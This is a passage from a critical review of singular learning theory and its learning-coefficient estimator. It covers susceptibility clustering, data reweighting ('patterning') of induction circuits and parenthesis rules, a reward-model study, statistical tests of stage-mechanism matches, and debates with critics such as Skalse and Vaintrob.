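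*Embryology of a Language Model*, by members of the same team, follows these responses through training. It plots each token as a point using UMAP, an algorithm that reduces many dimensions to two or three while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. The cloud of points was long and thin, and it thickened as the induction circuit formed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second pattern's share of the variation among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The average response to induction patterns had begun to grow slowly at around step 2,000, which fits the earlier finding that the heads start to compose long before their attention changes.

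The drawings also contained an unexpected structure. Space characters that follow many other spaces separated from the rest, and by the end of training they formed a "fin" ordered roughly by the number of preceding spaces. The model therefore seems to count spaces, but the team cannot fully explain how. All four seeds produced a similar overall picture. The fin may be prominent because the small vocabulary often treats spaces as separate tokens. UMAP can also distort distances between groups.

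In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) switched to the 14-million-weight Pythia model and stopped relying on drawings. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, and linked each token to those with the most similar susceptibilities. An algorithm then searched this network for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group. It found 510 clusters, including variable names in mathematics, words such as "thus" and "therefore", and commas in lists of email addresses.

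They compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Half of the clusters had a matching feature. This agreement is useful because the two methods are very different, but the features came from the 70-million-weight Pythia model, so a cluster could lack a match because the models differ. The clusters also remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

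Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by proving that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to patterns in the data. The weights depend only on the data, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. A cluster is evidence that the model distinguishes a pattern, but it doesn't identify the computation involved. These studies did not change the training data.

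### Reweighting the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet reversed the calculation. If χ is a table with one row per observable and one column per possible change in the data, a small change dh moves the observables by

dμ = χ · dh,

apart from a factor of nβ. One can therefore choose the desired dμ and solve for dh. Since there are usually far more possible data changes than observables, many solutions exist, and the team takes the smallest, dh = χ⁺·dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. They call this patterning.

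They first targeted the induction circuit. They scored each training token by its position along the second pattern, where tokens that continue an earlier sequence have strongly negative values. During retraining, they multiplied the loss on tokens scoring below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed gradually for scores between −2 and 0. They trained four networks for each setting.

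| Weight on induction tokens | Induction heads | Share of variance in the second pattern (one network each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 | One, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger than at weight 1 | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

The second column uses the prefix-matching score from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), so it does not depend on the susceptibilities. The scores for previous-token heads changed in a similar way. The last column measures strength less well, because it drops when the circuit is missing but does not rise when the circuit is stronger.

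Suppressing the circuit also somewhat changed the responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and every reweighted network had a higher loss on the original data than the unweighted ones. Scoring the tokens took about 500 times as much compute as training the model, even though the team scored only enough for 4,000 steps and reused them until about step 20,000.

It is hardly surprising that removing repeated sequences prevents a circuit for repeated sequences from forming, and a much simpler rule can select the tokens in such sequences. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) ignored the loss wherever the correct token continued an earlier matching pair. This rule covered 31.7% of the training tokens and required no posterior sampling. Wang and Murfet compared their weighted training only with unweighted training. Comparing it with this rule, and with a random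 selection of equally many tokens, would show what the susceptibilities add.

Wang and Murfet also altered the spacing fin by editing text, without any susceptibility calculation. The fin largely disappeared when they shortened runs of spaces to a single space. They then replaced half of all closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a similar fin grew for brackets while the loss on the original data hardly changed. These tests show that the drawings respond to what the model has learned, but each test changed a pattern in the data and produced a response to that same pattern.

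### Two ways to check parentheses

The second main experiment is a better test of the theory because it targets the coefficient itself. The task is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. For example, "(())" is correctly nested, but "())(" is not, even though it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The training data leave out incorrectly nested sequences with equal counts, so a network can answer every training question either by checking the nesting or by comparing the counts. A network that checks nesting rejects the omitted sequences and one that compares counts accepts them, so testing on them shows which rule the network learned. Li and colleagues had found in 2025 that networks trained on this task tend towards one rule or the other.

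At equal loss, the free energy formula favours the solution with the lower coefficient, so Wang and Murfet looked for data that would raise one solution's coefficient relative to the other's. In 30 of the existing networks, they measured the susceptibility of the whole network's excess loss to 1,024 training sequences. They then compared the three networks that were best at rejecting the omitted sequences with the three that were worst.

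The sequences with the largest differences had recognisable shapes. "Almost nested" sequences, such as "(())))", would be correct without their last two closing parentheses, and should raise the coefficient of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" sequences have numbers of opening and closing parentheses that differ by two and break the nesting rule for much of their length, and should raise the coefficient of the counting solution. The team generated about 18,000 to 19,000 new sequences of each kind and replaced ordinary incorrect sequences with several copies of them.

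Before retraining, they estimated the coefficients of 15 existing networks on the new data. They then trained 100 new networks on each data set, combining ten random initialisations with ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Estimated coefficient of counting networks | Estimated coefficient of nesting networks | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reference value | Reference value | 0.310 |
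| With almost-nested sequences | Hardly changes | Rises substantially | 0.004 |
| With almost-equal sequences | Falls | Falls much more | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained on the almost-nested data learned to count. With the almost-equal data, more networks checked the nesting. The team had meant this data to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but it lowered the coefficients of both solutions, and it lowered the nesting solution's more. They suggest that the change to the data was too large for a calculation based on infinitesimal changes. Almost-nested sequences, for instance, make up about 0.5% of randomly generated sequences but more than a third of the incorrect examples in the new data.

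In both cases, the solution whose coefficient had fallen relative to the other became more common. The predicted direction was therefore correct, even in the case where the design failed, but there were only two cases.

### Whether the coefficient decided the outcome

The retraining shows that the data caused the change in the learned rule, since a result from 100 networks per data set is unlikely to be a coincidence. But it does not separate the effect of the coefficient from the other effects of the data. Almost-nested sequences break the nesting rule only at the end, so they are hard to reject by checking the nesting. Almost-equal sequences break it over a long stretch, so they are easy to reject that way but hard to reject by counting. A researcher could have predicted both results from this difference in difficulty, without using the coefficient.

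In theory, it is also hard to see how reweighting could change the coefficient at all in this task. Wang and Murfet assume that both solutions have zero training loss, so neither can do better than the other on any sequence. If every sequence keeps some positive weight, reweighting multiplies the excess loss near a solution by a factor between the smallest and the largest weight. Like making a valley steeper, this can change the constant c in the volume law but not the exponent λ. Trained networks only approximate zero loss, so the argument may not apply to them exactly. Still, the measured changes may reflect steepness, which affects the estimate at finite temperature. At the team's settings, nβ = 100 and γ = 500, a direction with a curvature of 5 contributes only half its proper value, and making it steeper raises the estimate.

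Steepness also affects the posterior, because a narrower valley has less volume. The data could therefore have favoured one solution, as the Bayesian account requires, without changing that solution's coefficient in the strict sense. If so, the experiment supports the claim that the estimate measures how tightly the data constrain a solution, but provides less evidence about degeneracy.

The original data also call for caution. At equal loss, a coefficient gap of Δλ gives posterior odds of about n to the power Δλ, apart from constant factors. With 200,000 training sequences, a gap of 1 would mean odds of 200,000 to 1. Yet ordinary training produced both kinds of network. Either the true gap is a small fraction of 1, the constant factors nearly cancel its effect, or training does not produce solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between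 gradient descent and the posterior a hypothesis, and count their results as further evidence for it. That evidence is weak as long as differences in difficulty would lead to the same results.

The induction experiment leaves a larger gap in the argument, because the team reported no coefficients during retraining. Nobody knows whether the heads' degeneracy changed before their attention did, or whether both simply responded to the change in data. To isolate the coefficient's effect, one could look for data sets on which the two parenthesis rules are equally hard to learn but have different coefficients.

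### A reward model and tests by other researchers

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores responses so that developers can train another model to produce better ones. Such models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. The team used the losses on three parts of a benchmark as observables. Style points to the correct answer in the first part, is neutral in the second and points to the wrong answer in the third. They aimed to raise the loss on the first part and lower it on the other two, and derived a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs.

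Over five seeds, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style was misleading and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it was helpful. Average accuracy hardly changed. Unlike the induction experiment, this one included a control, which used weights based only on response length. Those weights overshot the target and did much more damage on a second benchmark, so the susceptibilities contained useful information beyond response length.

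The worst side effect was a 44.1-point fall in accuracy on sensitive questions that a model should answer, where style was helpful. Patterning had sharply reduced the weight of 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal, and the team suspected that this caused the fall. When they restored the pairs' normal weight and retrained the model, the fall shrank to 13.3 points. This is good evidence that researchers can trace an effect of patterning to particular data.

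None of these results bears directly on degeneracy, because the observables were benchmark losses, not coefficients. Wang and colleagues also used the same benchmark to define the target and to measure most of the success. The intervention was again far too strong for the small-change calculation to be accurate, so they used the calculation only to choose the direction of the change and tuned its strength by trial. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, though the resulting weights also worked on smaller and larger models in the same family.

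Murfet is an author of all the susceptibility studies described so far. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, a partly separate group (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) used susceptibilities to find the conditions under which a given input feature is most informative, and confirmed by experiment that this can guide the choice of data. They also tracked the emergence of skills such as detecting collisions. Their results support the method in a new setting but do not replicate the induction or parenthesis experiments.

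Truong (2026), an outside researcher, points out in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that a susceptibility describes an average over a posterior, and that the framework does not test whether a response is reproducible when training continues. Truong measured such responses directly in small transformers learning modular addition, by tripling the weight decay for 200 steps and comparing the result with an undisturbed copy. The responses were highly reproducible after 500 steps. Differences between checkpoints accounted for most of the variation, with a reliability of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

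Truong then tried to predict the responses from 15 properties of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, these properties contained information about the response that the loss and the size of the weights did not. But they did not reliably identify checkpoints from other runs that would respond similarly. They appeared to give an advantage of 16.1%, but 30% of placebo comparisons did at least as well. Susceptibilities were not among the 15 properties, so the result does not refute them, but it suggests that a measure that works within one run may not work in another. The induction experiment is somewhat reassuring because Wang and Murfet calculated the token weights from one trained network, and the weights had the intended effect in networks trained from other seeds.

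## How much a match between stage and mechanism proves

Most of the evidence that the coefficient follows a network's mechanisms is that its estimate changes at about the same training step as another measurement of the same network. This evidence is stronger when researchers can date both changes precisely, and when they tried few other measurements before finding one that matched.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, also trained a one-layer language model, which is too shallow for an induction circuit. At step 900, the predictions of both this model and the two-layer model came closest to the bigram frequencies, and both models began to use token positions and to improve quickly on common sequences. But the two-layer model's estimated coefficient rose up to step 900, while the one-layer model's fell between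 steps 400 and 900. The team did not closely investigate why, but they used different sampler settings for the two models, which may be part of the reason.

| Model | Estimated coefficient | Independent evidence | Agreement in time | Mechanism known beforehand? | Controls | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy autoencoder | Rose at each change of shape | Drawing of the arrows | Jumps as the loss drops | Yes, derived mathematically | Many seeds; direct sampling of the posterior | Pentagon to hexagon, never seen in training |
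| Two-layer language model | Rose, fell once, rose again | Bigram, attention and in-context scores | Close at step 900; circuit spread over several stages | Induction circuit yes, the rest partly | Five seeds, for the curve only | Last stage; cause of the fall |
| One-layer language model | Fell from step 400 to 900 | Bigram and position scores | Close at step 900 | Yes | Comparison with two layers | Boundary near step 400; cause of the fall |
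| Regression, unlimited rules | Rose, then fell for over half of training | Predictions; collapsing weights | Close at step 1,000, loose at 40,000 | Best predictions yes, collapse no | Five seeds, for the curve only; Hessian | Last stage; a change at step 23,000 |
| Regression, limited rules | Spiked at the change of strategy in some networks | Error on new rules | Close for some numbers of rules | Yes | Different numbers of rules | Missing spikes |
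| Single attention heads | Curves differed by type of head | Attention scores, ablation, path patching | Peaks on code as each induction head starts to work | Head types yes, multigram circuit no | Three more seeds, for the groups | Role of most multigram heads in the circuit |
| Modular addition | Peaked, then fell | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Peak comes earlier, fall lasts longer | Yes | 100 seeds, averaged | Derived formulas give the opposite order |
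| List sorting | Fell as heads divided the numbers | Tables calculated from the weights | Close, but the tables helped to set the boundaries | Partly | No weight decay; one or three heads | Fall with one head; change in a third head |
| Gridworld | Jumped at each change of policy | Exact comparison of policies | Jumps as the regret drops | Policies definable without the coefficient | 25 seeds; size of the weights | Fall while the policy stayed the same |
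| Parentheses | Changed with the training data | Accuracy on omitted sequences | Final networks only | Yes | Retraining, 100 networks per data set | Effect of difficulty |

Stages and mechanisms match most closely for quick changes that researchers can describe without the coefficient, such as a new shape in the toy autoencoder or a new policy in the gridworld. Most of these changes are also visible in the loss or the regret. The coefficient would be most useful where the loss shows little, but the independent evidence is usually weaker there. The main exception is the two-layer language model, where the bigram minimum and the induction circuit match boundaries that the loss does not clearly show.

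The direction of a change in the coefficient is weak evidence about the mechanism. The coefficient has fallen during several different developments, and the estimates for the one-layer and two-layer language models moved in opposite directions as the models learned the same skills. A change is a reason to examine a network at that point in training, but it does not indicate what a researcher will find.

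### Boundaries placed at random

Suppose someone divided the training of the two-layer language model at four random steps and then looked for a development in each stage. Long stages would nearly always contain one. Hoogland and colleagues used seven kinds of measurement for this model, from bigrams to in-context learning. Assume that each measurement changes once, at a random moment on the logarithmic scale from step 100 to step 50,000. The chance that a stage contains at least one change is then

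1 − (1 − f)⁷,

where f is the stage's share of that scale. For the stages the team actually found, this gives 95% for LM1 and 93% for LM2, so the mere presence of some development in them proves very little. The chance is 56% for LM4 and only 27% for the short LM3. For LM5 it is 74%, yet the team found nothing significant there, perhaps because the seven measurements mostly concern things a network learns early.

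A stricter test would count the events that fall close to a boundary. Before looking at the coefficient, researchers would list the events and decide how to date each one from its curve. They would then choose a tolerance, count the matches, and repeat the count for thousands of random sets of four boundaries. The p-value would be the share of random sets that matched at least as many events as the real set.

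Using the output-based method of their first preprint, Hoogland and colleagues had dated two events, at steps 7,000 and 17,700. Both lie within 10% of the step number of a boundary. If the four boundaries were placed at random, a single event would have about a 12% chance of lying that close to one, and both events would do so about 1% of the time, or about 4% with a tolerance of 20%. This is encouraging, but anyone who chooses the tolerance now already knows the dates, and the calculation ignores the two boundaries without such an event.

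Selective reporting could easily produce a match of this kind. If a team tried seven unrelated measurements and reported whichever had an event within 10% of a boundary, it would find at least one match by chance about 58% of the time.

Real events are also not independent. In their November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that several attention heads can specialise in the same period of training. One lucky boundary could then match all of them. A harder test would keep each set of boundaries intact and swap the sets between training runs. If the coefficient responds to the heads, the heads in each run should match that run's own boundaries best. Five runs and five sets of boundaries can be paired in 120 ways, so the p-value could be as low as 1/120. Hoogland and colleagues already have five coefficient curves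 and would only need to find when the attention heads specialised in the four additional runs.

### Choices before and after the match

The plateau rule would be more convincing if researchers published the boundaries for a range of smoothing and tolerance settings, because small shifts can matter. For example, *Embryology of a Language Model* places the end of LM3 at step 9,000 instead of 8,500. The difference may only reflect which checkpoints the team used, but it is a quarter of the stage's length.

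The rule used to detect transitions can also create patterns in the results. Lakkapragada found that transition times in the toy autoencoder fell into three clusters, and suspects that the detection method was partly responsible.

Researchers have even more freedom once the stage boundaries are set. Hoogland and colleagues write that, to validate the stages, they "search for concomitant changes" in the network's behaviour and structure. They had little freedom when matching a stage to the induction circuit. They had much more with the common sequences in LM2 and the collapsing weights in the regression model, because they could have kept looking until something fitted.

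The method can fail by marking a stage in which no mechanism changes, or by missing a mechanism that does change. The one-layer model's boundary near step 400 may be an example of the first failure. The regression model has several possible examples of the second. Its predictions for unusual inputs shrank rapidly between steps 1,000 and 4,000, then recovered for moderately unusual inputs until about step 23,000. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that such changes may reveal further substages, but no plateau in the coefficient separates them.

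Neither kind of error is easy to prove. If a stage has no known mechanism, researchers may not have found the mechanism yet. If a mechanism has no stage, it may be too small to affect the coefficient visibly. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they could be used to explain away almost any mismatch. To make the match between stages and mechanisms testable, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as a large change, for instance by how much the loss rises when they remove the new structure, and then check whether every change above that size coincides with a stage boundary.

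A mechanism can also be hard to date. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced a sudden change in the whole network. A sharp boundary could therefore be real even though no single head changed abruptly, and the mechanism would have no single date to compare with the boundary.

### Findings in networks with nothing to find

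In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Its simplest example uses a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some of the model's internal activity still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a small classifier trained on that activity did better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. In harder cases, an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network.

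The paper therefore recommends running the whole analysis on networks that lack the mechanism in question. The random network is one option, but it would not be the best one for the coefficient, because an untrained network has no stages to compare. A better control would be a network that trains normally but never forms an induction circuit. The networks that *Patterning* trained without any weight on induction tokens are close to this. They have almost no induction heads, and their susceptibilities to induction patterns are about a tenth of the usual size. If their coefficient curves still had boundaries near steps 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, those boundaries could not be specific to the circuit.

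Some existing results serve as partial controls for falls in the coefficient. The one-layer language model has no induction circuit, but its coefficient falls shortly before a bump in the loss, a fall that Hoogland and colleagues compare to the one in LM3. The coefficient also falls slightly in the one-head sorting network of Urdshals and Urdshals. These falls may have their own causes, but they make it harder to treat a fall as evidence of a particular mechanism.

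Twenty control networks could be enough for a formal test, because the smallest possible p-value with B controls is 1/(B + 1), which is below 5% when B is 20. Hoogland and colleagues needed about two hours on a specialised processor to estimate the curve for each additional seed, so the extra computation would be modest for a model of this size.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Much of the work on the coefficient is exploratory. Wang and colleagues used the coefficient to choose which heads to examine, then tested the resulting hypothesis by path patching. If it often gave false alarms, they would have wasted time, but the path patching would have been just as informative. The standard has to be higher when the match between stage and mechanism is itself the evidence, as it is for most stages of the language and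 regression models.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Barez and colleagues call the current evidence "largely retrospective". Researchers detect transitions and match them to known events after training, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. Elliott and colleagues instead say that researchers predicted various kinds of stagewise learning in the autoencoder and the transformers, then verified them experimentally.

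Singular learning theory led researchers to expect stages, and sometimes a particular direction of change, but it did not predict the training steps at which the stages would occur or the mechanisms involved. The most precise prediction, the switch near 600 data points in the toy autoencoder of Chen and colleagues, was about the Bayesian posterior, not training.

The plateau rule is badly suited to forecasting because a pause in a rising curve can be recognised only after the rise resumes, and the smoothing uses checkpoints from before and after the pause. A forecast would need a rule that uses only past checkpoints. At each apparent plateau, researchers could then write down which skill or group of heads they expect to change next, and have someone who has not seen the coefficient measure what changes.

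Hoogland and colleagues answer some of these objections well. They describe the coefficient as an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures, which researchers construct from a mechanism they already understand. Researchers can calculate the coefficient and place the boundaries without knowing about induction heads. This rules out one kind of circularity, though researchers can still choose measurements to fit the boundaries. The team also expects to detect only "macroscopic" changes.

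They also answer that the main stages appeared in all five seeds of both models, so noise in a single run cannot explain them. But a systematic error in the sampler would also repeat across seeds. A coincidence in timing between a stage boundary and a mechanism would repeat too, because, according to Barez and colleagues, capabilities generally emerge at similar points in training across seeds. If induction heads always form near the same step, any boundary near that step will match them in every run, whatever its cause.

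Researchers would learn more by changing when the induction heads form, as Wang and Murfet did when they gave induction tokens extra weight and the heads formed earlier. If the coefficient's stage boundaries moved by a similar amount in these networks, coincidence would be a much less plausible explanation for the match. The extra weight also changes the loss landscape in other ways, so the test would show that the boundaries follow the circuit's timing, but not which caused the other.

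### Judging a detector by its results

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied the search for gravitational waves and described a problem he called the "experimenter's regress". From 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting the waves, but other groups built detectors and found none. To settle the dispute, physicists had to know which detectors worked. They counted a detector as working if it gave the right result, but they disagreed about whether the right result was a signal or no signal.

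Researchers who estimate the coefficient in a transformer face a similar problem. They don't know the true value, so they adjust the sampler until the estimates are stable and plausible. Some also trust the estimator partly because its results look right. Hoogland and colleagues support using it away from local minima partly by pointing out that Chen and colleagues had obtained sensible results that way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the estimator's limitations but argue that it seems to give a useful signal in practice.

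Physicists often calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial signal of known strength. Collins objected that this works only if the artificial signal is enough like the real one. The same objection applies to calibrating on deep linear networks, whose coefficients are known exactly, because researchers use very different sampler settings for transformers.

Mechanistic findings also avoid the circularity, since researchers can calculate an attention score without a random walk or any theory of degeneracy. The evidence for the induction circuit is especially good because Catherine Olsson and colleagues intervened in its formation. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson's team changed the architecture so that the circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. A stage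 that matches this circuit therefore matches something researchers have established separately. The same is true of the shapes in the toy autoencoder and the policies in the gridworld, which researchers can check exactly.

Other mechanistic findings are less secure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites circuit-discovery methods that return plausible circuits even for random networks, and toy models in which many incompatible explanations fit equally well. Ablation can miss a component's role because other parts of the network compensate for the loss. A component's role can also change during training, so an explanation that is correct for one checkpoint may be wrong for another. Where the coefficient guided the search and the mechanistic evidence is weak, as with the collapse in the regression model, the argument remains largely circular because an uncertain finding and an uncertain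 estimate are each used to support the other.

Even a secure match does not establish what the estimate measures. It shows that the estimate responds to changes in the network, but other quantities can too. In experiments by Cullen and colleagues, for example, the trace of the Hessian also responded during grokking. To show that degeneracy matters, researchers would have to run the random-boundary test on such quantities as well and find that the coefficient matched more of the events than they did.

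Wang and colleagues hope that tracking heads in this way may eventually replace detailed analysis of each one. That would save a lot of work in large models, but researchers would lose the independent findings they now use to check the estimates. They could keep that check by analysing a random sample of heads without looking at their coefficient curves, then reporting how often the curves had led to the wrong classification.

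## Which way influence ran between theory and instrument

Engineers often get a machine to work long before anyone can explain it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water from a mine by 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish a general theory of how much work heat can do until 1824. Jesse Hoogland, who led much of the work on stages, uses this history to argue for theory in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), which recalls a steam boiler that exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, all based on experience. Thermodynamics followed within a few decades.

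Hoogland compares neural networks to engines and singular learning theory to a step towards their thermodynamics. Unlike the engine, which people developed by tinkering, the coefficient came from theory. Watanabe defined it decades before anyone could estimate it in a large network, and the estimator uses his result about temperature. The rule for identifying stages also came from the theory. Hoogland and colleagues expected a network to pause wherever a Bayesian posterior would settle around one solution, so they looked for plateaus.

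Tinkering did shape the settings. For a million data points, the theory's usual choice makes nβ about 72,400. Hoogland and colleagues found that such large values require the sampler to take tiny steps, in which the gradient eventually outweighs the noise, so they replaced the number of data points with the batch size of 100, which lowers nβ to 21.7. Chen and Murfet (2025) point out in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that Watanabe's theorem still holds if β is multiplied by a constant. But the theorem needs nβ to grow without limit as data accumulate, and here it stays fixed at 21.7.

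### The thermometer's problem

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang described a difficulty with instruments of this kind, which he called the problem of nomic measurement. A mercury thermometer measures temperature through the length of a mercury column, which requires a law relating the two. Testing that law requires comparing lengths with known temperatures, but the thermometer is what we use to find the temperatures. The choice of law matters because a mercury and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two fixed points can differ by several degrees in between.

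For the coefficient, the average rise in loss along the random walk corresponds to the length of a thermometer's column. The law is that this rise equals λ/(nβ). Researchers can't test the law in a transformer because they would need to know λ independently, and nobody can calculate it there. This problem closely resembles the experimenter's regress. Deep linear networks allow a check that the makers of early thermometers lacked, because mathematicians can calculate λ for these networks without measuring anything.

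In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without needing known temperatures, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much better. The coefficient allows a similar test, because estimates at different sampling temperatures should agree if the law holds, but Urdshals and colleagues found that their estimates did not agree.

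The two estimators that Cai compares, one based on the average loss and the other on its variance, make this test cheap. Both come from derivatives of the same function, so with accurate sampling

λ̂(average) − λ̂(variance) = dλ̂(average) / d log(nβ).

The gap between the two estimates therefore shows how strongly the usual one depends on temperature. In Cai's digit networks, the estimates were 253 and 180 after 40 passes through the data, and 373 and 228 after 100. If the sampling was accurate, raising nβ by 10% would have added about 7 to the usual estimate at the earlier checkpoint and 14 at the later one. Both estimates were higher at the later checkpoint, but both also depend on the instrument's settings.

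### Where the likeness to a gravitational-wave detector fails

Some instruments in physics also began with a theory. Einstein predicted gravitational waves from general relativity in 1916, and the LIGO interferometers first detected them directly in September 2015. Each interferometer has two arms four kilometres long, and the passing wave changed their lengths by far less than the width of a proton. Without general relativity, nobody would have known to look for such a small effect, or what signal two merging black holes should produce.

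General relativity governs the waves that the detector measures, so a signal of the wrong shape would have counted against the theory. Singular learning theory has a looser relation to neural networks. As Levine puts it, the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. Part of the theory still holds for a trained network, because the coefficient describes the shape of the loss landscape around a setting, and that shape doesn't depend on which algorithm found the setting. But the theory doesn't determine the order in which training visits settings, and the stages depend on that order.

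The free energy formula did not explain the falls in the coefficient, yet nobody abandoned the formula. Researchers concluded that training differs from Bayesian learning, or that the terms left out of the formula matter. This is reasonable, but it means that curves from ordinary training can neither refute Watanabe's theorem nor do much to confirm it. They test how closely training resembles Bayesian learning. In Hoogland's similar description of the method, researchers model training as an idealised Bayesian process, then check whether the predictions hold in networks trained by gradient descent.

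### The case for confirmation

Timaeus, a research organisation founded in October 2023 to which Hoogland and Murfet belong, makes a stronger claim. Its review of 2024 lists papers that "verify key predictions" of the theory. These are that networks learn in stages, that the stages correspond to structures in the data, and that changes in the local geometry of the loss reveal them.

The best argument for this view is that Watanabe developed the theory to study the asymptotics of Bayesian statistics with algebraic geometry, not to find attention heads. Twenty years later, the number he defined marked boundaries that the loss hardly showed, and it led researchers to a circuit that nobody had described. This would be surprising if the theory had nothing to do with how networks learn. The theory also passed a numerical test in the toy autoencoder, where the posterior switched from pentagons to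 hexagons close to the predicted amount of data. Murfet has said he was pleasantly surprised that the formula worked with so few data points.

The autoencoder result is good evidence that the formula can be accurate for a small Bayesian learner far from the infinite limit. The stages are much weaker evidence because other theories also predict them. Hoogland and colleagues trace the idea of stagewise learning in neural networks back to the 1990s, and the theory of deep linear networks explains one form of it without the coefficient. Singular learning theory adds a prediction about how loss and degeneracy trade off at each switch, but the larger networks fit that prediction only some of the time.

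### Skalse's criticism

The theory's supporters had also presented it as an explanation of generalisation, a network's ability to do well on new data. A large network could fit its training data in many ways that would fail on new examples, yet training usually finds one that works. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory doesn't explain why. It shows that Bayesian learning favours a low coefficient, but a low coefficient need not mean a simple function. Whether it does depends on how the model's parameters map to functions, and the theory makes no particular assumption about this.

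Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the single data point x = 1, y = 1 perfectly. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lower coefficient, so the model would be biased towards the more complicated function. Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which was lower. If we take each function in turn as the source of the data, each of the five terms contributes 1/2, whether its parameters multiply to zero or to one, so both coefficients are 5/2. The multiplicity, which breaks the tie, is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the theory predicts a slight bias towards the constant.

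The argument does work for a smaller model, f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x⁴. The function x⁴ corresponds to a = b = 0, where the loss behaves like a² + b⁶ and the coefficient is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The constant function 1 corresponds to a = 1 and b = −1, where the loss is quadratic in both parameters and the coefficient is 1. The theory therefore favours x⁴, the more complicated function. Skalse's general point is correct, and Murfet had already accepted that such models exist.

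In the discussion of the post, Murfet separated two questions. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data points can generalise at all, but agreed that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better. Murfet also accepted that some introductory posts had led readers to expect an answer to the second question. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* proposed stating the gap between what people want and what the theory currently offers at the beginning, perhaps in a table.

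They still disagreed about what the coefficient should measure. Skalse wanted it linked to the complexity of the function itself, such as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Murfet answered that the coefficient measures a different kind of complexity, namely how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting within a given model. *Proof idea*, an early sketch of a proof, tries to connect the two by showing that Bayesian learning on transformers amounts to a search over programs of limited size. If the proof succeeded, it would supply some of what Skalse found missing.

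Skalse was less concerned than Murfet about the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, because he regards the two as similar in practice. He objected more to the limit of infinite data. He also expected the theory to be useful for studying abrupt changes in training, which Murfet saw as its main use. His criticism therefore weakens the claim that the theory explains generalisation, but it barely affects the use of the coefficient as an instrument.

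### How much of the theory the instrument needs

Dmitry Vaintrob, who had measured the coefficient in modular addition with Panickssery, argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the estimator may work for reasons that have little to do with singularities. He admires the experiments but thinks they measure quantities familiar from physics, such as free energy and heat capacity, which exist with or without a singularity.

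Vaintrob's main objection is that the theory's limit may require far more data than anyone has, in the worst case an amount that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The limit is also fragile, since a tiny change to the loss can remove a singularity. For the loss 0.0001w² + w⁴, the exact coefficient is 1/2, but the estimate stays near 1/4 until nβ approaches 100 million. At any practical setting, the instrument detects a near-degeneracy that does not affect the exact coefficient. This tells us something useful about the network, but the theorem about the limit does not explain why the instrument detects it.

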